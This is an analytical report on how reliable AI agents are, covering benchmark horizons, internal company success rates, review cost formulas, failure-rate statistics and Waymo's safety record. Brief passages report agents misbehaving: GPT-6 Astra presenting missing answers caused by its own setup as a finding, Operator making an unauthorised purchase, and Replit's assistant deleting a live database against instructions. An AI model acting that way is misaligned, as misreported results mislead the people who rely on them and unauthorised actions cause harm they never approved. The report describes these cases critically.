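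The choice of measures and weights matters too. The group settled on its list of measures before running the experiments, so it couldn't pick ones that made progress look slow. But the overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, while a bank, for example, would care far more about wrong payments than about varying costs. An outside review on PREreview criticizes the lack of guidance on choosing weights, and questions whether some measures overlap so much that the score counts the same quality twice. It also objects to using an AI judge to rate harm when nobody has established how reliable that judge is.

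Two benchmarks are a narrow base for such a broad claim. Each of the 26 tasks on τ-bench accounts for nearly four percentage points, so small differences between agents mean little. Its maintainers now mark the original release as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, and have moved on to corrected and harder versions. The high robustness scores may also reflect the test more than the agents. Rabanser and colleagues note that they did not test larger disruptions, such as a database moving to a new structure or a service changing its interface, both of which happen regularly to companies that run agents for months. Each benchmark also used a single harness, and a harness that retries failed steps or asks a person for help could give the same model a quite different profile.

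### Whether errors become less coherent on longer tasks

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied another aspect of consistency, whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong aim or by acting more or less at random. They split a model's error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes between runs. If a booking agent always flies people to Oregon when they want Maine, its error is all bias. If it picks a different wrong destination each time, its error is mostly variance. They define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance.

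On all the tasks and leading models tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting. The effect of model size varied, but in several experiments larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This fits the Princeton finding on consistency in larger models. Measuring incoherence also avoids the problem of agents that look steady because they always fail, since steady failure counts as bias.

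Incoherence, however, is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while an agent gets better. Suppose an agent's total error is 10 units, of which 8 are bias and 2 are variance. If a better model removes 6 units of bias and no variance, total error falls to 4 and incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. The result therefore describes the kind of failure that remains, and is not evidence that longer tasks or larger models make agents less reliable overall. The kind of failure affects how people can deal with it. Voting removes much of the variance but leaves the bias. Random failures are harder to anticipate, because a mistake seen last week may not come back in the same form.

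### Whether reliability will follow capability

METR is more optimistic. It expects horizons at high success rates to keep pace with the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has so far. If it is right, agents will become reliable at any given task, reaching a 99% success rate roughly two to three years after a 50% rate, by the earlier calculation.

Arithmetic supports METR up to a point, because an agent has less room to be erratic as its average success approaches 100%. Outcome consistency can be as low as 0.36 at 80% average success, but no lower than 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The gap in pass^8 between a steady and an erratic agent also shrinks. It is 63 percentage points (80% against 17%) when both average 80% success, but only 7 (99% against 92%) when both average 99%.

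Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly reliable, but they think this is of little practical use because today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep building harder benchmarks as agents improve. Their reply is weaker for a company that has an agent process the same kind of refund for three years, since that company benefits from every gain in accuracy and doesn't move on to harder work. A company that always gives its agents the hardest work they can just about manage will keep meeting tasks on which results vary from run to run, as GPT-5's did on about a third of tasks near its horizon.

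Rabanser and colleagues also concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve fast. In February they calculated that if reliability kept rising at a constant rate, agents would reach 100% in three years. They don't expect that, because they think, as Karpathy does, that each further nine will be about as hard as the last. METR's forecast is compatible with this, so the disagreement is over whether general progress will add those nines or developers will have to work on reliability separately.

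The existing evidence can't settle this, because METR has no direct measurements above 80% and the Princeton dashboard stops at models from mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra. A useful experiment would be to run several generations of models on the same large set of short tasks, a thousand times per task. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail a task about ten times, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time would fail about once, so a thousand attempts would show most of the difference. If failure rates keep falling by a similar factor with each generation, METR is right. If they settle at 1% or 2% while horizons on long tasks continue to double, some failures don't go away with greater capability.

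Researchers could also compare old and new models at the same accuracy by giving each one tasks on which it succeeds 80% of the time. The new model's tasks would be much harder. If it is more consistent on these than the old model is on its easier tasks, and better at flagging doubtful results, then reliability is improving separately from accuracy. If the two models do equally well on both measures, agents become reliable only on work that has become easy for them.

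Discrimination deserves particular attention in either experiment, because METR's horizons don't measure it and it has improved little. If an agent makes mistakes in ten of a thousand bookings, but those ten are reliably among the fifty it is least confident about, a person has to check only those fifty to catch all ten.

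## How benchmark results compare with results on real work

Researchers chose the tasks in τ-bench and METR's tests partly because they could score the results. At work, people give agents whatever needs doing, often with vague instructions and missing background. Evidence on how agents handle such requests was scarce until 2026, when OpenAI began publishing success rates for tasks from its own research staff and other groups tested agents on jobs that companies normally pay people to do.

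### Success rates inside OpenAI

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with nobody stepping in to help. That was up from 23% in March. Over the same period, the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. These figures come from a report OpenAI published on 18 November, as covered in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

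OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), describes the basic method. An AI agent judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excludes those with uncertain outcomes. The company calls its measurements preliminary. It updated the method before November, so the measurements in the two reports don't form a single series.

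Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. If 50 of every 100 tasks had a clear outcome and 23 of those succeeded, OpenAI would report 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. The published rates are more likely to be too high than too low, because the unclear tasks are probably the ones whose results are hard to check, and agents tend to do worst on those.

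METR's formula turns the two bands into rough horizons. The calculation below treats each band as a single task length in the middle of its range, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied slope, k | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
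| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but still very fast. The 80% horizon hardly moved, but this result is uncertain because 16 minutes lies far outside both bands and a small change in either success rate would shift it a lot.

Success also varied with the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for users.

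That spread makes the trend hard to interpret, because overall success can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and the success rates stayed at those just given. If monitoring grew from 20% of the tasks to 60%, overall success would rise from 36% to 57%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign.

The bias could also run the other way, since people give better agents harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Among individual users outside OpenAI, the share who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's researchers have become similarly ambitious, the two-to-four-hour tasks they delegated in October may have been harder than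 those in March, and the true improvement would be larger than it appears. Running October's agents on a sample of March's tasks would largely separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks.

In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition includes the words "under human direction", so an agent can meet it, and be very useful to a researcher who checks on it, even if it succeeds at only 35% of much shorter tasks when left alone. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents completed unaided were less than half of all successes,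 and agents succeeded with or without help at least 70% of the time.

Google and Anthropic have published results that are harder to compare. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly sped up the company's AI research and development from end to end, and that people remain involved even where agents have automated parts of it. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The 26% is a share of all the work, so it doesn't show how often Claude succeeds at the tasks people give it.

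### Naam's comparison

On 21 November, Naam compared the horizons observed inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark horizons, which Naam estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of the models each company uses internally. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the one observed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one observed inside Google. The horizons predicted by *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, were 111 and 114 times as long as those observed, respectively.

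Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so their internal 80% horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. The 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes calculated from OpenAI's two bands, which suggests that Naam's method is not the reason the figure is so low.

However, the figure of 26.7 hours looks too high. The best models had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks in September, and METR has usually found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter, which gives an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. Naam's lower ratios fit this much better, since 33 times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours and 41 times 9 minutes is about 6 hours. The gap to explain is therefore 33 to 41 times.

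The gap would be smaller at a 50% success rate, where forty hours is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October data. Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable for anyone who wants to rely on an agent, but it makes the comparison more sensitive to the shape of the curve. METR (2026) reported in March that reasonable alternatives to its curve would raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. That would widen the gap, unless a similar correction applied to the internal data.

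Naam addresses three objections in an addendum. The first is that the ECI might be the wrong index for this purpose, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does better on some of its benchmarks than on others. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. The index rose 12 points in the ten months from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, while METR's horizons doubled nearly three times, so each point corresponds to roughly a quarter of a doubling. Using the software score, which is two points below the overall score, would therefore shorten the predicted horizon by less than a third.

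Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would miss what the best agents can do. Lee puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 three points above Astra on software. A large lead wouldn't affect the 33-fold gap, which is between OpenAI's models on benchmarks and OpenAI's models at work. It would weaken the claim that agents everywhere are this limited, but outsiders can't settle that because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's study of the company. Naam criticizes Anthropic for the redactions and praises OpenAI for publishing more.

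The objection about impossible tasks is the strongest. A benchmark designer tries to include only solvable tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there, or to use data it has no permission to open. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, that makes its 80% horizon four times shorter when k is 1, and eight times shorter when k is 0.66. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. The true share of impossible requests is unknown, but a fairly ordinary share could explain much of the gap.

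### How much of the gap comes from the tasks

The two figures Naam compares may also measure human time differently. METR times newcomers to the code, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take. If that means the time an OpenAI researcher would need, a 12-minute task could count as one to three and a half hours on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 33 times to between 2 and 7 times.

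The kind of work could matter just as much. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing serving code, two jobs in the same company. On METR's curve, a drop of that size corresponds to tasks becoming 11 times longer with a k of 1, or 39 times longer with a k of 0.66. That is about as large as the whole gap between benchmarks and real work. Some of the difference may arise because the serving tasks are longer, but it shows that an average depends heavily on which tasks go into it.

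METR's tasks also leave out most of the communication that real work involves. METR (2026) noted in January that none of them includes a back-and-forth with a person. A researcher at OpenAI, by contrast, may start with a loose request and correct the agent after seeing the first results. If the agent then succeeds, that success no longer counts as unaided.

Together, these differences could explain all of a 33-fold gap. But they overlap, so one can't simply multiply them, and nobody has measured them on the same tasks. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, which it described as easier and more verifiable. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about how to interpret this.

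Naam is right that someone who reads METR's hours as hours of ordinary office or research work will expect far too much. But the evidence doesn't show that the charts are wrong. METR's chart measures how quickly agents improve at well-specified software tasks, and OpenAI's figures at 50% success also show fast improvement on messier tasks. Naam's point about growth is more worrying. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict, and the calculation from the two bands also shows little growth at 80%. If better data confirm this pattern, agents' capability at work is growing much faster than their reliability.

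### Agents given real jobs

Epoch AI tested agents on tasks that its staff do regularly and graded the results against the standards it sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The October trial tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric, a list of requirements for the finished work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

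Hong and colleagues consider this a failure because an editor would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. Someone who read only the conclusion would have learned something false, and nothing in the output pointed to the mistake. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style and still produced a graphic with too much information.

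In November, Epoch AI repeated the trial with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that all six models fell short of the standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores.

Eleven tasks from one employer are a small sample, and a capable newcomer to Epoch AI might not meet every requirement either. The test also gets harder as agents improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now use it for that step. A score on only the remaining tasks understates how much of the work agents have taken over.

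The Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects, shows much faster progress. It measures how often people judge an agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A reader who commented on Hong and colleagues' article reports that the index had 240 projects in 23 fields. In the early results, according to the same reader, 45.6% of the failures were work below professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed work. A client would therefore notice most of these failures on opening the files.

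The scoring rule explains part of the jump. A freelance project counts only if the client would accept all of it, whereas Epoch AI's rubric gives credit for each requirement met. If a project has ten independent requirements and the agent must meet them all, an agent that meets each one 69% of the time completes about 2.5% of such projects, and one that meets each 92% of the time completes about 43%. Steady improvement on individual requirements can therefore produce a sudden rise in the share of projects completed. By the same arithmetic, an agent that meets 65% of the requirements would complete about 1% of the projects, so Epoch AI's 65% and the index's 41.3% are hard to compare.

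### Code that passes its tests

The same problem arises with software, where benchmarks usually count a change as correct if it passes automatic tests. The maintainers of a project, who decide what goes into it, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the program easy to change. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work rather than on automatic tests alone, and that maintainers would reject many changes that pass the tests.

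Rejections by maintainers can greatly shorten an agent's horizon. If maintainers reject three in ten of the changes that pass the tests, whatever their length, an agent has to pass 71% of the time for half its work to be acceptable. With a k of 1, its 50% horizon falls to two-fifths of the published figure. It has no 80% horizon, because at most 70% of its work would be accepted. A rejected change can still be useful, since a maintainer may need only a few minutes to fix it. But that fix requires supervision, and a company that merges code automatically would be left with the unreadable code.

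In October 2026, the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which grades each change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it, that is, accept it into the project. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Even the strongest agents therefore fail about half of these tasks, while older coding benchmarks no longer separate the best models.

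### Why training helps most where results can be checked

Across all these tests, agents do best when the task is clearly defined and the result is easy to check. In its June progress report, METR (2026) said that agents at AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. These were projects where progress was easy to verify, such as rewriting an existing program or making one run faster. The agents were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment.

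This follows from how companies train AI models. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to success, so it needs a way to tell successes from failures. If a model solves a coding problem in 5 of 100 attempts, good tests identify exactly those five.

There are no such tests for a proposal on which research project to fund. A company can use a second model as the judge, but judges make mistakes. If only five of 100 proposals are good, and the judge accepts all five along with one in ten of the bad ones, about two-thirds of the proposals it accepts will be bad. Training will then reinforce the bad proposals too, along with whatever made them persuasive to the judge. The problem is much smaller on tasks the model already does well. If 50 of the 100 proposals were good, the same judge would accept 50 good ones and only five bad ones.

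Human experts are better judges but very slow. An expert who needs half an hour per proposal would take 50 hours to grade 100 proposals for one problem, and training uses many problems.

Checks also help an agent recover from mistakes while it works. Claude Fable 5.1 got no error message when it made a cluttered graphic, nor did GPT-6 Astra when it treated a fault in its own setup as a discovery.

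On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs that a computer can check. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. A proof checker rejects a formal proof with such a mistake, but an error in a written argument can go unnoticed until a careful reader finds it.

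METR tried to measure the other end of the range in its November update. As described earlier, Kinniment and colleagues reported poor results on judgment, including AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff did not find useful. But according to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". An agent can evidently pass METR's bar without designing something its staff would want to use. This is still progress, but a doubling time can't be calculated from two such labels. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain hard to establish.

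The most important open question is whether training on checkable tasks also improves judgment. The Remote Labor Index is good evidence that progress extends beyond checkable work, since people judge its projects and the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Accounts from OpenAI's researchers are more mixed. According to The Rundown AI, they still complain about "AI slop" and poor research judgment. When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

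## How reliable an agent must be before it can be left alone

Researchers at OpenAI get a lot of use from agents that complete fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, because someone checks the results. Few companies would let the same agents pay suppliers overnight unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. The success rate an agent needs varies by job, depending on how much harm a failure would do and how easily a person could have caught it.

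### When a review pays for itself

Suppose an agent fails at a share f of its tasks and each failure costs H dollars. Without review, it loses f × H per task on average. If a person reviews every result at a cost of c and catches a share d of the failures, the average cost becomes c + f × (1 − d) × H. The review pays for itself when this second figure is lower, which simplifies to

f × d × H > c

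Take a review that costs $20, about twenty minutes of somebody's time, and catches 90% of failures. The failure rate at which it stops paying depends almost entirely on the harm:

| Cost of one failure | Break-even failure rate | Success rate needed to drop the review |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 11% | 89% |
| $2,000 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| $20,000 | 0.11% | 99.89% |
| $200,000 | 0.011% | 99.989% |

If a failure costs less than about $22, reviewing the agent's work costs more than it saves, even if the agent always fails.

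Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Rabanser et al., 2026), submitted to a US government standards body, estimates that agents working alone in critical infrastructure or public safety will need three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%), and adds that no current agent comes close. With the $20 review, three nines is the right threshold when a failure costs about $22,000, and five nines when it costs about $2.2 million. Agents have yet to reach even two nines (99%) on long tasks, since the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by roughly two to three years.

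The cheaper it is to review an agent's work, the more reliable the agent must be before the review can be dropped. If a wrong flight costs $400 to put right and a one-minute check costs $1, the check is worth doing until the booking agent fails less than 0.28% of the time. If the check cost $20, the company could drop it at 5.6%. A poor review lowers the standard just as an expensive one does. A reviewer who catches only 30% of failures stops being worth $20 while the agent still fails much more often, so the company has reason to improve the review before concluding that the agent is safe.

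The break-even rate shows when to stop reviewing the agent's work, but not whether to use the agent at all. Suppose the agent saves $100 per task compared with a person doing the work, and a failure costs $200,000. At a 1% failure rate, review costs $20 per task and the failures it misses cost another $200 per task on average, so the company loses money even if it checks every result. Using the agent with review starts to make sense below a failure rate of 0.4%, and review remains worthwhile until the rate falls below 0.011%.

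The break-even rule works best when applied separately to each kind of task, because an average can hide a group of tasks that often fail. Suppose an agent handles 900 routine requests, of which 0.1% go wrong, and 100 unusual ones, of which 19% go wrong. Its overall failure rate is about 2%. If a failure costs $1,000, the break-even rate is 2.2%, so a company that applied the rule to the average would review nothing. Reviewing only the unusual requests would cost $2,000 and prevent about $17,000 of harm. The rule can also be applied separately to each level of the agent's confidence if that confidence predicts its mistakes, but in the Princeton tests it often didn't.

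### What the rule leaves out

In the formula, one loss of $200,000 counts the same as a thousand losses of $200. However, a company with $150,000 in the bank can absorb the small losses over several years but can't survive the large one. Such a company should keep reviewing the agent's work even when its failure rate is well below break-even, for the same reason that people buy insurance. Some harm can't be sensibly priced or can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought some for $31.43 without permission, a mistake that was easy to put right. They also describe one that wasn't, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

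The rule also counts only the costs to whoever pays for the review. If a failure costs the company $200 and its customers another $1,800, the company breaks even at a failure rate of 11%, but the company and its customers together break even at 1.1%. Legal liability can close this gap by making the company pay for its customers' losses, as the tribunal did in the case of Air Canada's chatbot.

Some failures hit many copies of a model at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each run the same agent, and each has a one in 9,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, the agent fails at about one business per day, and the supplier's staff can help it. If the failures all come from one shared fault, triggered by an event that happens about once in 9,000 days, nothing goes wrong for perhaps 25 years, and then the agent fails at all 10,000 businesses on the same day.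 The average number of failures is the same, but the harm is probably much worse in the second case, because nobody has the staff to help 10,000 businesses at once and the years without failures gave no warning.

A company learns an agent's failure rate, f, mainly by reviewing its work, so a company that stops reviewing loses its main way of finding out whether f has changed. Even when reviewing everything is no longer worthwhile, there is a good case for checking a random sample.

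### What can stand in for reliability

A company can change each term in the rule without improving the agent. An automatic check lowers the share of failures that get through, while an undo button or narrow permissions lower the harm from each one.

Formal mathematics is the extreme case of automatic checking. Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a program can check every step. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Even an agent that fails 999 times in 1,000 can be worth running on this kind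 of work, because its failures waste only computing time.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written. People still have to check that the statement, and the definitions it depends on, mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because no proof checker can do this. It is much less work than reading the proof.

Automatic tests can check fairly well whether a program has been ported correctly, meaning rewritten in another language without changing what it does, because engineers can run the old program's tests on the new version. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes a project in which Claude, supervised by one engineer, ported about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days. The project depended on automatic checking because one person can't closely read nearly 50,000 lines a day.

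A test suite lets through more errors than Lean does, because it covers only the behaviour its writers thought to test. As with the AI judges used in training, these missed errors matter more when good results are rare, so a very unreliable agent is safe to use only if the check is nearly perfect. Suppose a check passes every good result and one in a hundred bad ones. About 0.1% of the results that pass are wrong if the agent is right 90% of the time, but about 8% are wrong if it is right only 10% of the time.

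Being able to undo an action reduces the harm a mistake does. If a company can recover 95% of a $200,000 loss, the effective harm is $10,000 and the break-even rate rises from 0.011% to 0.22%. The Princeton researchers consider rollback especially important where no person reviews the work. But somebody has to notice the mistake in time. In the United States, a traveller can generally cancel a ticket for free within 24 hours of buying it, if the flight is at least a week away. This makes a wrong booking nearly harmless if the traveller reads the confirmation email that evening, but doesn't help someone who finds out at the airport. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, though a delay before sending gives some of the same protection.

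Restricting an agent's permissions limits the harm it can do. A booking agent with a payment card limited to $500 can't lose more than that on one trip. But a limit per task does little when many copies of an agent share a fault. A thousand copies with $500 each can waste $500,000 in a morning unless there is also a limit on their combined spending.

Together, these measures can reduce losses more than any plausible improvement in the agent. Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices, gets 1% of them wrong and can lose $200,000 on each mistake. The average loss is then up to $2,000 per payment. The company adds a program that compares each payment with the original order and stops 95% of the wrong ones. It sends every invoice above $5,000 to a person, and it holds payments for a day, during which staff or suppliers spot half of the remaining errors. The program now misses an error in one payment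 in 2,000. Those errors cost at most $2,500 on average, because none exceeds $5,000 and half are caught during the hold, so the expected loss is at most $1.25 per payment. A $20 review of each payment would cost more than it saved, even though the agent still gets 1% of invoices wrong.

That calculation is a little too favourable, because the safeguards may share blind spots. If the original order was wrong, the payment will still pass the comparison, and the supplier may keep the money without reporting the error. Failures that survive one check tend to look right, so a second check will usually catch a smaller share of them than it would of all failures.

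### How to show that failures are rare

A company that wants to leave an agent alone has to know its failure rate, and very low rates take a lot of evidence. If an agent fails at a rate f and its runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n, which is close to e^(−fn) when f is small. This chance drops to 5% when fn is about 3. So after n clean runs, one can be 95% confident that

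f < 3/n

Thirty clean runs show only that the agent fails less than 10% of the time. The break-even failure rate is 0.011% when a failure costs $200,000, and an agent needs about 27,000 clean runs to show that its rate is below that. If it fails once, it needs about 43,000 runs in total.

These numbers hold only if someone can tell whether each run was clean. A reviewer who misses one failure in ten needs about 30,000 apparently clean runs to support the same conclusion, and more if the missed failures are a kind nobody recognizes.

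An agent that is reliable enough may also fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is half the break-even rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 27,000 runs without a failure. The chance rises to 74% if its failure rate is a tenth of the break-even rate.

The runs must also be independent and realistic, which rules out the easiest ways to collect them. Running an agent 270 times on each of 100 tasks could produce 27,000 results in a weekend, but they would cover only 100 tasks. Some tasks are much harder for an agent than others, even when its results also vary from run to run. If all 27,000 runs succeeded, the evaluator still couldn't rule out that the agent has trouble with up to about 3% of similar tasks. The requests must also resemble those of real users, including their odd phrasing, missing details and broken attachments.

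New models make reliability harder to show, because the count of clean runs starts over with each one. The booking company that handles a thousand trips a month would need 27 months to collect 27,000 clean runs, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out only three months apart. If the company upgrades every three months, it gets only 3,000 runs per model and can never show a failure rate below 0.1%, even if the true rate is a hundred times lower. With that 0.1% limit, it can safely drop the $20 review only when a failure costs less than about $22,000.

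The old record still has some value after an upgrade, since the new model will probably handle most of the same requests well. The Princeton researchers recommend regular re-testing because they found that an update can change an agent's reliability in ways its accuracy doesn't show, and that newer models are not always more reliable. Replaying old requests on the new model catches common problems but is much less likely to catch rare ones. A new fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a thousand replays.

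A company can also keep using the old model for as long as the supplier offers it and build up a longer record, but it then gives up the new model's improvements, possibly including a lower failure rate. Fast progress may therefore help unsupervised use by lowering the true failure rate with each release, but it also hinders such use by leaving less time to demonstrate that rate.

### Targets from aviation and industry

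Engineers in older industries have set numerical limits on failure for decades, and they tie the limit to the harm, as the break-even rule does. US aviation guidance has a scale on which a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft may happen at most once in a billion flight hours. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, has four levels. For equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown valve, each level allows a tenth of the failures of the one before:

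| Kind of failure | Highest rate allowed | Clean record needed by the 3/n bound |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial, level 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 30 demands |
| Industrial, level 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Aviation, major | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 300,000 hours |
| Aviation, hazardous | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 30 million hours |
| Aviation, catastrophic | 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

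Rabanser and colleagues quote 1 in 100,000 for level 4, the strict end of its range. The break-even failure rate is 11% when a failure costs $200 and 0.011% when it costs $200,000, close to the limits for levels 1 and 4. The comparison is loose, because a shutdown valve is needed only in rare emergencies, while an agent may do hundreds of tasks a day.

Engineers calculate from an aircraft's design whether it meets the aviation target, because test flights would take too long. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years to log three billion hours. For example, if three separate systems can each do the job, and each fails once in 1,000 flight hours, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, provided that the failures are independent.

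The analogy with agents fails on that proviso. Three pumps wear out at different times, but three copies of one language model will probably all read "Portland" as Oregon. Using models from different companies may help, though models trained on much the same text could share many mistakes. Aircraft engineers also know what each part is for and the conditions it must work in, so they can list the ways it might fail, whereas a general-purpose agent takes whatever request a person types. A certified design also stays much the same for years, with a formal process for approving changes, so its past record remains useful evidence of its reliability.

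The Princeton researchers want standards bodies to borrow the method, with guidance that sets different requirements for healthcare, finance, customer service and software according to the harm a failure could do. Copying the numbers too would be a mistake, because a limit of one failure in a billion would rule out agents for nearly everything, including jobs where a failure costs $200 and a 10% failure rate is fine.

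### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis have the longest public record of a complex AI system working with nobody at the controls, though they are not language-model agents. California lets companies remove the driver in stages. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold a permit to test with a driver, six have received a permit to test without one, and three have received a permit to deploy driverless cars. Companies can also lose these permits, as Cruise did with both of its driverless ones.

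By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes causing injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less common. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses public crash reports and a peer-reviewed method. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

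Even this record is too short for a meaningful comparison of deaths, so Waymo doesn't report them separately. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the 3/n calculation to estimate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than American drivers. Waymo's total has only just come close to that distance, and it combines many versions of the software. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles.

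The comparison also covers only surface streets, but Waymo's cars had trouble on freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. In May 2026, it paused them nationwide after cars drove into construction zones. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) counts at least 13 such cases before a recall in June to fix the software. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered the same closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

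California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from these incidents, but it stopped driverless freeway rides in every city. On 30 November it recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

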